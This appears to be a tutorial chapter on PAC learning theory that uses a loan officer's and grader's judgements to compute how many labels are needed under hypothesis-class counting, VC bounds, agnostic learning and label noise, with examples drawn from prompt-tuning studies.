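Akinwande and colleagues tested how easily prompts overfit by flipping some of the training labels at random. Accuracy fell on both the training and test images, whereas a class rich enough to shatter the training images would have fitted the flipped labels too. This is unsurprising, because they had thousands of images and the natural logarithm of the number of possible prompts was only about 540 (five tokens for each of ten categories, from a vocabulary of 49,408). With a class of that size, a bank of a few hundred marks would not be well above the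 logarithm.

In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that the number of labels needed for a prompt's performance to carry over to new cases grows in proportion to the prompt's length, and that no slower growth is enough in the worst case. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, their lower bound implies that 133 labels are too few for 50-token prompts under some model and distribution of cases. With probability at least 90%, some prompt's success rate on those labels differs from its overall success rate by at least 90 percentage points. They construct this model for the proof, so a commercial grader won't necessarily behave this badly.

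Limiting the vocabulary makes the class smaller. Akinwande and colleagues used a language model to find which tokens were likely, given the names of the image categories. Their strictest cutoff kept 185 of 32,000 tokens. For a 50-token prompt, that would cut the logarithm of the class size from 519 to 261. Prompts from the smaller vocabularies had tighter bounds but slightly higher error.

These counts leave out the model itself, which is valid only if the model has not been trained on the judgements. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out such training for CLIP, whose training data is not public. The bank's private marks are less likely to have been in a model's training data than labels from a public benchmark.

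### When one number describes the judge

Knowing how the officer decides can shrink the class to a single unknown number. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, study people who make yes/no decisions without knowing the right answer, such as a doctor deciding whether to treat a possible heart attack. They assume that the person minimises expected cost. There are four costs, one for each combination of decision and right answer, but Laidlaw and Russell prove that the decisions depend on only one number:

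c = (C₁₀ − C₀₀) / (C₁₀ + C₀₁ − C₀₀ − C₁₁)

Here C₁₀ is the cost of deciding yes when the right answer is no, C₀₁ is the cost of the opposite mistake, and C₀₀ and C₁₁ are the costs of correct decisions. The person says yes whenever yes has a probability of at least c of being right.

Suppose the officer thinks a default costs £4,000, losing a good customer costs £1,000, and correct decisions cost nothing. Then c = 4,000/5,000 = 0.8, and the officer approves applicants with at least an 80% chance of repaying. If the bank can work out these chances from its records, the officer's possible policies are thresholds on one quantity, so their VC dimension is 1, however many features the chances depend on.

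Laidlaw and Russell want to estimate the threshold c itself, which is harder than predicting decisions. They show that ln(2/δ)/(p_c × ε) observed decisions are enough to estimate c to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Here ε is the error in c rather than the share of wrong predictions, and p_c measures how common cases near the threshold are. If 10% of applicants have a repayment chance up to 0.1 above c and another 10% up to 0.1 below, 37 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.1 at δ = 0.05. If only 1% fall in each range, the bound rises to 369.

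Clear-cut cases give no information about c. If every applicant were certain either to repay or to default, officers with very different values of c would make the same decisions. The bank could predict those decisions perfectly, but it could not distinguish between those values of c, however much data it had.

The result assumes that the repayment chances are known, which Laidlaw and Russell concede is rare in practice. The officer may also ignore some features. If the bank knows which ones, it can calculate the chances from the remaining features and apply the same formula. If it doesn't know, it has to consider every policy the officer might be following. The number of decisions needed then depends on the VC dimension of that larger class of policies, and grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

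### Fixing the class before seeing the marks

Suppose the bank looks at 200 marks, writes one rule that reproduces all of them, and declares that rule to be its class. The class has one member, so the logarithm of its size and its VC dimension are both 0, but an accurate count would include every rule the bank might have written for different marks.

Prompt tuning easily runs into this problem. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps revising a grader's prompt as feedback arrives. In one of its methods, a language model reads some feedback and writes twelve new scoring guides. The system then tests these and the current guide on a separate batch and keeps the best. The logarithm of 13 is only 2.6, but 13 is the right count only if the test batch influenced none of the candidates. By default, the test batch consists of the records that the system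 used to write prompts in the previous round, so the current guide may already be fitted to them. Six of the twelve new guides are revisions of that guide.

In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), researchers repeatedly adjusted a grading prompt, using the model DeepSeek, to match 540 human labels. On 108 held-out labels, DeepSeek's agreement with people fell from 0.555 to 0.350, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement for another model, Kimi, went from 0.712 to 0.711. The researchers suspected overfitting and chose Kimi. One plausible reason is that they had tuned the prompt to DeepSeek's mistakes rather than Kimi's.

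Structural risk minimisation relaxes the requirement by letting the bank list several classes in advance and choose among them after it has seen the marks. Vapnik (1991), in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, contrasts this with empirical risk minimisation, which uses one fixed class and picks the rule in it that makes the fewest mistakes on the data.

*Structural Risk Minimization*, a set of lecture notes from the University of British Columbia, gives the example of decision trees of depth 1, 2, 3 and so on. The trees of each depth k form a class with its own weight, and the weights must add up to at most 1. A common choice is 6/(π²k²), which gives about 0.61, 0.15 and 0.07 for the first three depths. The bank multiplies δ by each weight to get the failure probability for that class. These probabilities add up to at most δ, so the guarantees for all the classes hold at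 once with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner can then choose the rule with the smallest sum of training error (the share of the collected marks it gets wrong) and a penalty for the richness of its class.

This flexibility only slightly increases the number of judgements needed. For trees of depth 3, the failure probability drops from 0.05 to about 0.0034. In the finite-class bounds, that has the same effect as raising the logarithm from 21.7 to 24.4.

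Each rule in the bank can also have its own weight p, which gives it a complexity of ln(1/p). For prompts, Akinwande and colleagues use the probability that a language model would generate the prompt as its weight, so natural phrases have much lower complexity than random strings of tokens. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) make the weights more informative by first including in the model's input that the task is to detect hate speech. "Is this hate speech?" then has a complexity of only 17.4, compared with 83.3 for a much longer prompt that they had tuned for accuracy.

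With 150 to 300 labels, their bound on the short prompt's error was 46.8% at 90% confidence, far above its measured test error of 11.2%. For the longer prompt, the test error was 14.1% and the bound was 163%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. The difference between the two test errors was within the margin of uncertainty. The weights, like the classes, must not depend on the labels used to calculate the bound. If the bank uses some judgements to design the weights, it has to calculate the bound from the others.

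### Signs that the class is too poor

If the class is too poor, training error stays high as judgements are added, although with very few judgements even a poor class may contain a rule that fits them all. In the "cleared debts or collateral" example, every conjunction is wrong on at least 25% of applications, so the chance that a given one fits 50 judgements perfectly is at most 0.75⁵⁰, or about one in 1.8 million. There are 59,049 conjunctions, so the chance that any of them fits all 50 is below 4%. As judgements accumulate, the training error of the best conjunction settles near 25%, and so does its error on new applications.

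A class that is too rich for the data has low training error but much higher error on new cases. Akinwande and colleagues tested a very poor class and a richer one on OfficeHome, a collection of images of everyday objects. Hand-written prompts, the very poor class, were wrong on 92.6% of the training images and 92.8% of the test images. Because these figures are almost equal, more labels would not have helped. Searching a richer class for better prompts cut the errors to 7.0% and 11.5%. The gap between training and test error grew from 0.2 to 4.5 percentage points, but this increase was small compared with the fall in test error.

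Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, varied the richness of the class directly by changing how many questions a decision tree could ask. They trained the trees to predict whether four language models would choose "he" or "she" in sentences giving a person's birth period, location and occupation. Training mistakes fell as they allowed more questions. Trees with 10 questions could make five mistakes or fewer, but fitting every training sentence for all four models required 18 questions. Each model's preferred pronoun for a given sentence is fixed, so inconsistent labels did not cause the remaining mistakes. However, the algorithm builds trees one question at a time, so it may have missed smaller trees that fit just as well.

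With a human judge, high training error can also come from inconsistent marks or from information the learner doesn't see, such as the covering letter. If the officer gives the same marks a second time but no rule in the class fits them, the bank needs a richer class or more features. Switching to a richer class at this point is a choice based on the marks, so the bank should collect fresh judgements for that class unless it was on the original list.

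## Computing the number of judgements when labels are reliable

Once the class is fixed, the bank can work out how many judgements to collect. The easiest case is when the class is finite and contains the officer's own rule, and the officer never makes a marking mistake. The learner can then pick any rule in the class that agrees with every judgement. A bad rule could also agree with them all by luck, so the bank needs enough judgements to make that unlikely.

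### Counting the rules

Call a rule bad if its error is greater than ε.

1. A bad rule predicts a random judgement correctly with probability less than 1 − ε.
2. The judgements are independent, so it predicts all m of them correctly with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
3. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances (the union bound). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H|·e^(−εm).
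4. This is at most δ when

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For the 59,049 conjunctions, ln|H| is 10.99 and ln(1/0.05) is 3.00, so the bank needs 13.98/0.10, or 140 judgements. A given bad conjunction fits all 140 with probability at most 0.9¹⁴⁰, about one in 2.5 million. If the bank uses (1 − ε)ᵐ instead of the simpler exponential, 133 judgements are enough.

Increasing confidence takes far fewer extra judgements than increasing accuracy. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the number from 140 to 156, while halving ε instead doubles it to 280. A class with a thousand times as many rules needs only 69 more judgements.

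The union bound is pessimistic because it ignores overlap between rules. A conjunction that requires cleared debts and collateral makes nearly the same decisions as one that also requires a third, very common feature. The marks usually eliminate both rules or neither, but the bound adds their chances of surviving as if both could never survive together. The derivation also requires every mark to be correct, since one mistaken mark could eliminate the officer's true rule.

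### Counting patterns of decisions

There are infinitely many linear rules, because their weights can be any numbers, so the formula above seems useless for them. But on a given batch of applications, most linear rules make exactly the same decisions as many others. Sauer's lemma limits how many different strings of decisions a class of VC dimension d can produce on m applications. The earlier expression for this limit, (em/d)ᵈ, is a looser version of

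C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i applications from m.

The lemma follows from the fact that any collection of strings shatters at least as many sets of applications as it has strings, counting the empty set. A single string shatters the empty set. For a larger collection, we split the strings by their decision on the first application and assume the fact holds for each half. The whole collection shatters every set that either half shatters. If both halves shatter a set, the whole collection also shatters that set with the first application added. The whole collection therefore shatters at least as many sets as the two halves' counts combined, which is at least the number of strings. Since the class shatters no set with more than d members, it has at most as many strings as there are sets of at most d applications.

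The limit is exact for threshold rules and intervals. With eleven possible feature counts, from zero to ten, there are 1 + 11 = 12 threshold rules and 1 + 11 + 55 = 67 intervals.

Sauer's lemma counts decisions on a fixed batch, whereas a rule's error depends on applications outside it. The standard solution is to imagine a second batch of m judgements. If a rule has an error above ε but makes no mistakes on the first batch, it makes at least εm/2 mistakes on the second with probability at least one half, provided m is at least 8/ε. Now pool the 2m applications and deal them into two batches at random. All of the rule's mistakes land in the second batch with probability at most 2^(−εm/2). The class produces at most (2em/d)ᵈ strings on the pool, so the union bound gives

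Pr(some bad rule fits every judgement) ≤ 2 × (2em/d)ᵈ × 2^(−εm/2)

The number of strings grows only as a power of m, while the last factor shrinks exponentially, so the bound eventually falls below any δ. In 1989, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, turned this kind of argument into a formula for the number of judgements:

m ≥ max{ (4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) }

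For linear rules on ten features, d is 11. The first term is 213 and the second is about 6,180, so the bank needs about 6,180 judgements.

Much of that number comes from simplifying the probability bound to get a neat formula. If the bank instead tries values of m in the bound itself until the result drops below 0.05, it finds 2,346 judgements are enough.

The loan example needs even fewer judgements because there are only 1,024 different applications. By Sauer's lemma, linear rules can produce at most about 3 × 10²⁵ different sets of decisions on all of them. The natural logarithm of that number is 58.7, so the formula for finite classes gives 617 judgements. The VC formula gives a much higher number because it also covers features that can take any value, such as income. For conjunctions, whose VC dimension is 10, it gives 5,618 judgements, compared with 140 from counting the rules. When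 all the features are yes/no, the bank should therefore use the formula for finite classes.

### How few judgements could be enough

Any learner needs a minimum number of judgements. Suppose two candidate rules differ only on one type of application, which makes up slightly more than ε of arrivals. A learner can't tell which rule is right from a batch without that type. Blumer and colleagues used an argument of this kind to show that a learner needs at least (1 − ε)/ε × ln(1/δ) judgements, which is 27 for the bank. This bound hardly depends on the class of candidate rules.

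Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, added a bound of (d − 1)/(32ε), which grows with the VC dimension d and holds for ε up to 1/8 and δ up to 1/100. The bank's δ of 0.05 is outside that range. Even at δ = 0.01, with ε = 0.10, the VC bound requires only four judgements for linear rules, while the simpler bound requires 42. The VC bound is the larger of the two only when d is at least 134. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) improved its coefficient by a factor of 8/3, which raises the four judgements to nine. The VC bound is mainly useful for showing that the number of judgements must grow in proportion to d/ε.

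Sutherland's proof starts from a shattered set of d applications. One of them makes up most arrivals, and the other d − 1 split the rest equally. A batch can easily miss more than half of the rare ones, and the learner can then only guess the labels of those missed.

Adapting this argument to the loan example gives a more useful number. Conjunctions can label the ten applicants who each lack a different feature in every possible way. Suppose nine of these applicants each make up just over 10% of arrivals and the tenth makes up the rest, so that a wrong prediction on any of the nine misses the target. After 42 judgements, each of the nine has about a 1.2% chance of not having appeared. If the officer's decisions were coin tosses, the learner would guess wrong half the time on any that had not appeared. Its overall chance of missing the target would be about 5.3%, so the chance is above δ for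 at least one conjunction. Conjunctions therefore need at least 43 judgements in the worst case, and 133 are always enough. For linear rules, which include the conjunctions, the range is 43 to 617.

### Removing the extra logarithm

The VC upper bound contains d·log(1/ε)/ε, while the lower bound contains only d/ε. From 1989 to 2015, nobody knew which was right in general, but there was no gap for some classes. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues showed that their lower bound has the right order for kCNF, the class of rules that require every condition in a list to hold, where each condition is an "or" of at most k features or their absences. With k = 1, these rules are the conjunctions. The counting bound agrees for conjunctions, since the logarithm of 3ⁿ is about 1.1n and the VC dimension is n.

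The extra logarithm comes from learners that fit the judgements but are wrong on cases they haven't seen. Suppose an officer approves all of 110 equally common applications, and the class contains every rule that refuses at most 11 of them. A learner could fit every judgement and still refuse 11 unseen applications. Its error would stay at 10% until fewer than 11 were left unseen, which takes about 110 × ln 10 ≈ 253 judgements, compared with d/ε = 110. A better learner would approve everything. However, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) notes in its survey of earlier work that, for some classes, the logarithm is unavoidable for any learner that must output a rule from the class.

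The solution was to combine several rules by vote. Suppose one rule is wrong on 20% of applications, and the learner fits a second rule to 1,000 fresh judgements. The first rule is wrong on about 200 of these, and the second gets all 200 right. The second rule is therefore likely to be fairly accurate where the first one fails, so the two are rarely wrong together. In 2015, Hans Simon reduced the logarithm to a very slowly growing factor by taking votes among rules fitted to separate batches of judgements.

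Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, removed the factor completely by letting the batches overlap, so that each rule learns from more data. With 1,024 judgements, the algorithm first makes four blocks of 256. It sets one block aside for further division and makes three branches, each of which keeps a different pair of the other blocks. Each branch then divides the reserved block in the same way, and the process continues until one judgement is left. The result is 243 overlapping subsamples of 683 judgements each. The learner fits a rule to every subsample and predicts by majority vote. Hanneke proved that the number of judgements this needs is of order

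(d + log(1/δ)) / ε

which matches the lower bounds up to a constant factor.

Hanneke acknowledges that the constant is large. The proof gives a sample size of (1,800/ε)(d + ln(18/δ)), or about 304,000 judgements for linear rules. That is 49 times the figure from the 1989 formula. The 1989 formula gives the smaller number for any ε above about 10⁻⁶⁶. The newer result establishes how the required number of judgements grows, but the bank can't use it to choose a sample size.

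Later work found that much simpler voting schemes are also optimal. One is bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. It draws random subsamples from the judgements with replacement, fits a rule to each and takes a vote. Larsen proved in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* (2022) that bagging reaches the optimal order with a number of subsamples that grows only logarithmically with the number of judgements, N. The number of subsamples in Hanneke's algorithm grows as N^(log₄ 3), or roughly N^0.79, according to *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (2026).

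*Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) proves that three rules are enough. The method splits the judgements into three equal blocks, fits one rule to each and takes the majority vote. The vote is wrong only where at least two rules are wrong, and the main step of the proof limits how much the mistakes of two independently fitted rules can overlap. Earlier work had come within a doubly logarithmic factor of this result. The proven constant is 10⁷, which would mean 1.4 billion judgements for linear rules, so again the result describes only how the required number of judgements grows.

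A drawback of voting is that the combined rule may not belong to the class. For example, if one conjunction requires cleared debts, another requires collateral and a third requires a steady job, their majority vote approves anyone with at least two of the three, which no conjunction can express. A bank that wants to show the officer a simple list of conditions may prefer to fit a single conjunction, especially since the bound for conjunctions has no logarithmic factor for voting to remove. For single fitted rules in general, *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (Hanneke, 2015) reports that the best known bounds exceed the optimum by a logarithmic factor, and shows that the factor disappears in some cases.

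Three votes are not always enough if applicants can alter their applications to mislead the predictor. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, studies learners that can use the class only by requesting rules that fit a batch and withstand such changes. For some classes, these learners must fit exponentially many rules in d, however many judgements they have. With enough rules, the number of judgements bagging needs still grows only linearly with d.

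For ordinary learning with reliable labels, the main remaining gap is therefore in the constants. *The Exact Sample Complexity of PAC-learning Problems*, a 1996 report, called the lack of exact sample sizes a major obstacle to using the VC dimension in practice. The bank still gets its most useful numbers by counting the rules in its own class.

### When no rule fits perfectly

If the class might not contain the officer's rule, the learner chooses the rule with the fewest mistakes on the batch. It can't discard a rule after one mistake, because every rule may make some. Choosing this way works if every rule's training error is close to its true error.

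Hoeffding's inequality says that for one fixed rule, the two differ by more than t with probability at most 2e^(−2mt²). Set t = ε/2 and add up over the class. The chance that any rule is off by more than ε/2 is then at most 2|H|·e^(−mε²/2), which is at most δ when

m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / ε²

The calculation uses ε/2 because two error estimates can be off. The chosen rule's measured error may be up to ε/2 below its true error, and the measured error of the best rule in the class may be up to ε/2 above its true error. The chosen rule's true error is therefore at most ε above that of the best rule.

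For the conjunctions, the formula gives 200 × 14.675, or about 2,935 judgements, 21 times as many as in the realizable case. Sutherland's version of the formula replaces 2|H| with |H| + 1, because underestimating a rule's accuracy matters only for the best rule. This reduces the number of judgements by about 140.

| Class | Some rule fits perfectly | No rule need fit |
|---|---|---|
| At least s of ten features | 55 | 1,235 |
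| 20 fixed prompts | 60 | 1,337 |
| Conjunctions | 140 | 2,935 |
| Trees asking at most three questions per applicant | 247 | 5,070 |
| Linear rules | 617 | 12,478 |
| All 50-token prompts | 5,786 | 115,867 |
| Every function of ten features | 7,128 | 142,694 |

These numbers come from the two counting formulas with ε = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, rounded to the nearest judgement. The last row shows how crude the formulas can be, because a consistent officer could mark all 1,024 applications once and the bank would then know every answer.

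In the agnostic case, the number of judgements needed grows with 1/ε² because the learner has to compare error rates. In the realizable case, the learner can reject a rule with error ε at its first mistake, which comes after 1/ε judgements on average. In the agnostic case, the learner may have to tell a rule with 25% error from one with 35%. After 140 judgements, the observed error of the better rule typically varies by 3.7 percentage points either way, and with thousands of rules in the class, some may look ten points better than they are. After 2,935 judgements, the typical variation is 0.8 points. Halving the variation takes four times as many judgements.

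When the best rule is nearly perfect, the penalty is smaller, since a low error rate varies less from batch to batch. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, describe exactly how the cost moves between the two cases. If L* is the error of the best rule in the class, the number of judgements grows in proportion to

(d + log(1/δ)) × (L*/ε² + 1/ε)

At ε = 0.10, the second bracket is 10 if some rule is perfect, 11 if the best rule is wrong on 1% of applications and 35 if it is wrong on 25%. Older bounds for optimal learners had an extra factor that grew with the fifth power of a logarithm. Mathiasen and colleagues' learner matches the known lower bound at every value of L*, up to a constant. The constant they prove is 7 × 10⁸, so this formula too shows only how the number of judgements grows.

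The agnostic bound also covers officers who mark identical applications differently. A consistent officer whose rule lies outside the class can be cheaper to learn from. Ben-David and colleagues study this case with a learner that memorises the officer's answer to every application in the batch and uses the best-fitting rule for all the others. The saving depends on the diameter K of the class, which is the largest number of applications on which two of its rules disagree. Up to logarithmic factors, and for a fixed δ, the number of judgements is at most of order

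(K^(1/3) × d^(2/3) + d) / ε

so it grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

For conjunctions, K is 1,024, because a rule that requires collateral and a rule that requires its absence disagree on every application. The benefit appears only at small ε. For a class of two rules with this diameter, Ben-David and colleagues' explicit bound is about 2,860 judgements at ε = 0.10, more than the 876 from Hoeffding's inequality. At ε = 0.01, their bound is about 28,600 and Hoeffding's is 87,600.

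Ben-David and colleagues also construct classes for which their bound can't be improved by more than logarithmic factors. When K is infinite, which can happen if features take unlimited values, the number of judgements needed can return to order d/ε² even with a consistent officer. Their upper and lower bounds for that case depend on different measures of the class's richness, and they leave open whether the two measures always coincide.

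### Setting ε when failures are rare

A function that always predicts a pass has an even lower error when failures are rarer than the 8% in the earlier example. If the officer fails only 2% of the classifier's answers, this function has an error of 0.02 without using any judgements, so ε must be below 0.02.

The bank can choose ε by deciding what share of the failures it wants to catch. If the officer fails a share r of the answers, a function with error ε misses at most ε/r of the failures. To catch at least a share c, the bank should set

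ε = (1 − c) × r

For r = 0.02 and conjunctions in the realizable case, this gives the following numbers.

| Failures caught, at least | ε | Judgements | Expected failures among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | 0.10 | 140 | 3 |
| Half | 0.01 | 1,399 | 28 |
| Four-fifths | 0.004 | 3,496 | 70 |
| Nine-tenths | 0.002 | 6,991 | 140 |

A batch of 140 judgements has a 6% chance of containing no failures. At ε = 0.004, missed failures and false alarms total at most four per 1,000 applications.

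The expected number of failures in the last column does not depend on how rare failures are. To guarantee that it catches four-fifths of them, the bank needs about 70 failures in its batch whether r is 2% or 0.5%, but finding that many takes four times as many judgements at 0.5%.

In the agnostic case, the basic formula requires about 1.8 million judgements for conjunctions at ε = 0.004, which is impractical. But the bank can always add one more rule to its class, the function that predicts a pass every time. The best function in the class then has an error of at most 0.02, and by Mathiasen and colleagues' result the number of judgements needed grows with 0.02/ε² + 1/ε rather than 1/ε². At this ε, the first expression is 1,500 and the second is 62,500.

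## Allowing for wrong and conflicting judgements

A tired officer sometimes clicks pass when they mean fail. The figure of 140 judgements for conjunctions assumes no such mistakes. If each judgement has a one in ten chance of being wrong, the chance that all 140 are right is 0.9¹⁴⁰, or about one in 2.5 million. The learner will almost certainly discard the officer's true rule, and it may have no rule left.

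The learner can choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest marks. The number of marks this takes depends on how often the officer makes mistakes and which applications the mistakes are on.

### Random mistakes

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) introduced the simplest model, in which each mark has the same probability η, the noise rate, of being the opposite of the judge's settled verdict, regardless of the application or the other marks. The paper's example is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from searches that occasionally miss a hidden stash. The noise rate must be below 1/2, because at 1/2 the marks are random, and above it they fit the opposite of the true rule better than the rule itself.

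A recorded mark can disagree with a rule in two ways. Either the rule is wrong and the mark is right, or the rule is right and the mark is wrong. If the rule's true error is e, these have probabilities e(1 − η) and (1 − e)η, which add up to

observed error = η + (1 − 2η) × true error

At η = 0.1, the officer's own rule disagrees with 10% of the marks, and a rule with a true error of 10% disagrees with 18%. Noise narrows the gap between them from 10 percentage points to 8. The number of judgements needed to detect a gap between two error rates grows with the inverse square of the gap, so noise multiplies that number by 1/(1 − 2η)². This factor is about 1.6 at η = 0.1, 6.25 at 0.3 and 25 at 0.4.

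Angluin and Laird's bound for a finite class is

m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

which is the basic agnostic formula with ε(1 − 2η) in place of ε. For conjunctions, 2,935 judgements become 4,586 at η = 0.1. A bank that knows only an upper limit on η can use the limit instead.

The error in this guarantee is measured against the officer's settled verdicts, not the recorded marks. At η = 0.1, a function that matches every settled verdict still disagrees with 10% of the marks, and one that agrees with 82% of the marks matches 90% of the settled verdicts.

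Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can also take a lot of computing. With ten features, a computer can check all 59,049 conjunctions, but with 40 features there are about 10¹⁹. Angluin and Laird prove that the search is NP-complete even for conjunctions that can only require features to be present, so a fast method that always works is unlikely to exist. They avoid the search by testing each condition separately. If the officer requires collateral, only mistaken marks can make applicants without it look approved, so the share of them who do is about η. If the officer often approves people without collateral, the share is clearly higher, and the learner drops the condition. The resulting rule may not have the fewest disagreements, but with high probability its error is within ε.

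### Why random noise need not cost 1/ε²

When no marks are wrong (η = 0), Angluin and Laird's formula gives 2,935 marks, although 140 are enough. The proof bounds each rule's observed error separately, but a wrong mark often counts against many rules at once, and comparing rules directly takes advantage of this.

Suppose a rule h differs from the officer's rule on more than a share ε of applications. On the other applications the two rules make the same predictions, so a mistaken judgement counts against both. Where they differ, each correct judgement counts against h and each mistaken one counts against the officer's rule. So h can agree with at least as many judgements as the officer's rule only if at least half of the judgements where they differ are mistaken. With 350 judgements, ε = 0.10 and a mistake rate of η = 0.1, the rules differ on about 35 of the judged applications, and on average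 only three or four of those judgements are mistaken.

The Chernoff bound, a standard limit on the chance of such coincidences, says that h does at least as well as the officer's rule with probability at most e^(−εm(1 − 2√(η(1−η)))). Adding this up over the class gives

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (ε × (1 − 2√(η(1 − η))))

Without noise, this is the formula for reliable marks. Random noise raises the number of judgements by a factor of at most 2/(1 − 2η)², but the number still grows with 1/ε because a share 1 − η of the disputed marks agree with the true rule, however few disputed applications there are. In the agnostic case, the number can grow with 1/ε² because the disputed marks may split almost evenly between two rules.

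| Noise rate | 1/(1 − 2η)² | Angluin and Laird's bound | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,935 | 140 |
| 0.1 | 1.56 | 4,586 | 350 |
| 0.2 | 2.78 | 8,153 | 699 |
| 0.3 | 6.25 | 18,344 | 1,675 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 73,375 | 6,920 |

These numbers are for conjunctions at ε = 0.10 and δ = 0.05.

Angluin and Laird mention that Laird had already found a bound that grows with 1/ε. For classes of VC dimension d, Caro (2020), in *Binary Classification with Classical Instances and Quantum Labels*, combined Laird's method with Hanneke's voting scheme and showed that the number of judgements needed is of order

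(d + log(1/δ)) / (ε(1 − 2η)²)

Caro studied labels that are quantum states. Measuring one sometimes gives the wrong answer, which has the same effect as a judge's mistake. According to Caro, the sample-size bound has the best possible order. But its proof has a constant in the thousands and, for linear rules on ten features, covers only δ below about 0.0009. The bank should therefore calculate its sample size from the finite-class formula.

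### Measuring the noise rate

The bank can estimate η by collecting two marks on the same application. If the marks are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability of agreement is

A = (1 − η)² + η²

Rearranging gives (1 − 2η)² = 2A − 1, so the factor for noise is 1/(2A − 1), which the bank can calculate from A without working out η. At 77% agreement, the factor is 1/0.54, or 1.85, and η is about 0.13. At 55% agreement, the factor is 10.

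A small check gives only a rough estimate. If the officer marks 100 applications twice and gives 77 of them the same mark both times, the 95% confidence interval for A runs from about 69% to 85%, and the factor could be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.7.

The two marks must also be independent. An officer who remembers the application, or who misreads the same line both times, will repeat the mistake, and the bank will underestimate η. Heinecke and Reyzin (2019), in *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise*, assume the extreme case, in which a worker always gives a repeated item the same label, so agreement is 100% whatever the noise rate.

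Using different officers avoids this problem if their settled verdicts are the same. If two officers have noise rates η₁ and η₂ and agree at rate A, then 2A − 1 equals (1 − 2η₁)(1 − 2η₂), so we can't tell from one agreement rate which officer is less reliable. With three officers, we can work out each one's noise rate. Suppose the first agrees with the second on 74% of applications and with the third on 66%, while the second and third agree on 62%. The three values of 2A − 1 are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (1 − 2η₁)² = 0.64, so the first officer's noise rate is 0.1. The same method gives 0.2 for the second and 0.3 for the third.

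Angluin and Laird estimate η without repeated marks. The officer's true rule has an observed error of exactly η, and no other rule's is lower, so the lowest observed error in the class is an estimate of η. Their procedure first tests whether η is below 1/4. If the data do not support this, it raises the bound to 3/8, then 7/16, halving the distance to 1/2 and collecting more judgements each time.

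This method works only if the class contains the officer's rule. In the earlier example of an officer who accepts either cleared debts or collateral, the best conjunction was wrong on 25% of applications. The procedure would treat these errors as noise, even if the officer always judged the same application the same way. The bank can check this by having the officer judge some applications more than once. If the judgements agree, the bank can look for a richer class of rules instead of collecting more judgements.

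### Unequal and borderline mistakes

Officers may overlook a bad answer more often than they object to a good one. If both noise rates are below 1/2, the direct comparison still works with η set to the larger rate, because every disputed mark is right with probability at least 1 − η. Caro's result also allows unequal rates.

If one of the rates is above 1/2, agreement can be very misleading. Suppose that on reflection the officer would fail 8% of the classifier's answers, but overlooks 60% of these and makes no other mistakes. Two independent marks then agree about 96% of the time, so the noise rate appears to be only 0.02. Yet the function that always predicts a pass disagrees with 3.2% of the marks, while the officer's true rule disagrees with 4.8%, so a learner that minimises disagreements will choose the function that always predicts a pass, which catches none of the answers the officer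 would fail.

For noise of this kind, *PAC-Learning with General Class Noise Models* by Jabbari, Holte and Zilles proposes choosing the rule whose predictions best match the marks after allowing for the expected noise, and gives conditions under which this works. In the example, the officer fails 40% of the bad answers and none of the good ones, so a learner that knows these rates can recognise a bad type of answer by its fail rate of near 40%.

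When failures are rare, even a low noise rate that is the same for good and bad answers can make many of the recorded fails wrong. Suppose 20 answers in 1,000 deserve a fail and the noise rate is 2%. The officer will then fail about 20 bad answers and 20 good ones, so about half of the recorded fails are mistakes. A bank that wants examples of failures should have someone check the recorded fails.

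Mistakes are also more likely on borderline applications. The easier version of this problem is Massart noise, where each application has its own noise rate but no rate exceeds a fixed limit below 1/2. The direct comparison also covers this case, so 350 judgements are still enough for conjunctions when the limit is 0.1.

A condition named after another statistician, Alexandre Tsybakov, allows noise rates up to 1/2 but limits how many applications come close to it. Suppose that at most 10% of applications have a noise rate above 45%, at most 5% have one above 47.5%, and so on in proportion. A rule that is wrong on only the most doubtful 10% may then have an observed error just 0.5 percentage points above the true rule's, compared with 10 points if there were no noise. Matching the officer's settled verdicts to within ε can take a number of judgements that grows with 1/ε³. Predicting the marks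 with an observed error within ε of the true rule's is easier, and the number grows only with 1/ε^1.5. The second goal is probably more sensible, since an officer whose marks on an application are almost random hardly has a settled verdict to predict.

Jabbari and colleagues also study a model in which the chance of a mistake on an application is the share of similar applications that deserve the opposite answer. A rule that sets a threshold on one quantity remains learnable in this model, because the chance of approval never falls as the quantity rises. But some classes of finite VC dimension become unlearnable. For example, if the officer makes an exception for one unusual type of applicant and refuses everyone similar, most judgements on that type may be wrong, and the learner can't tell whether the exception exists. In another version of the model, experts make fewer mistakes on the kinds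 of application they see often.

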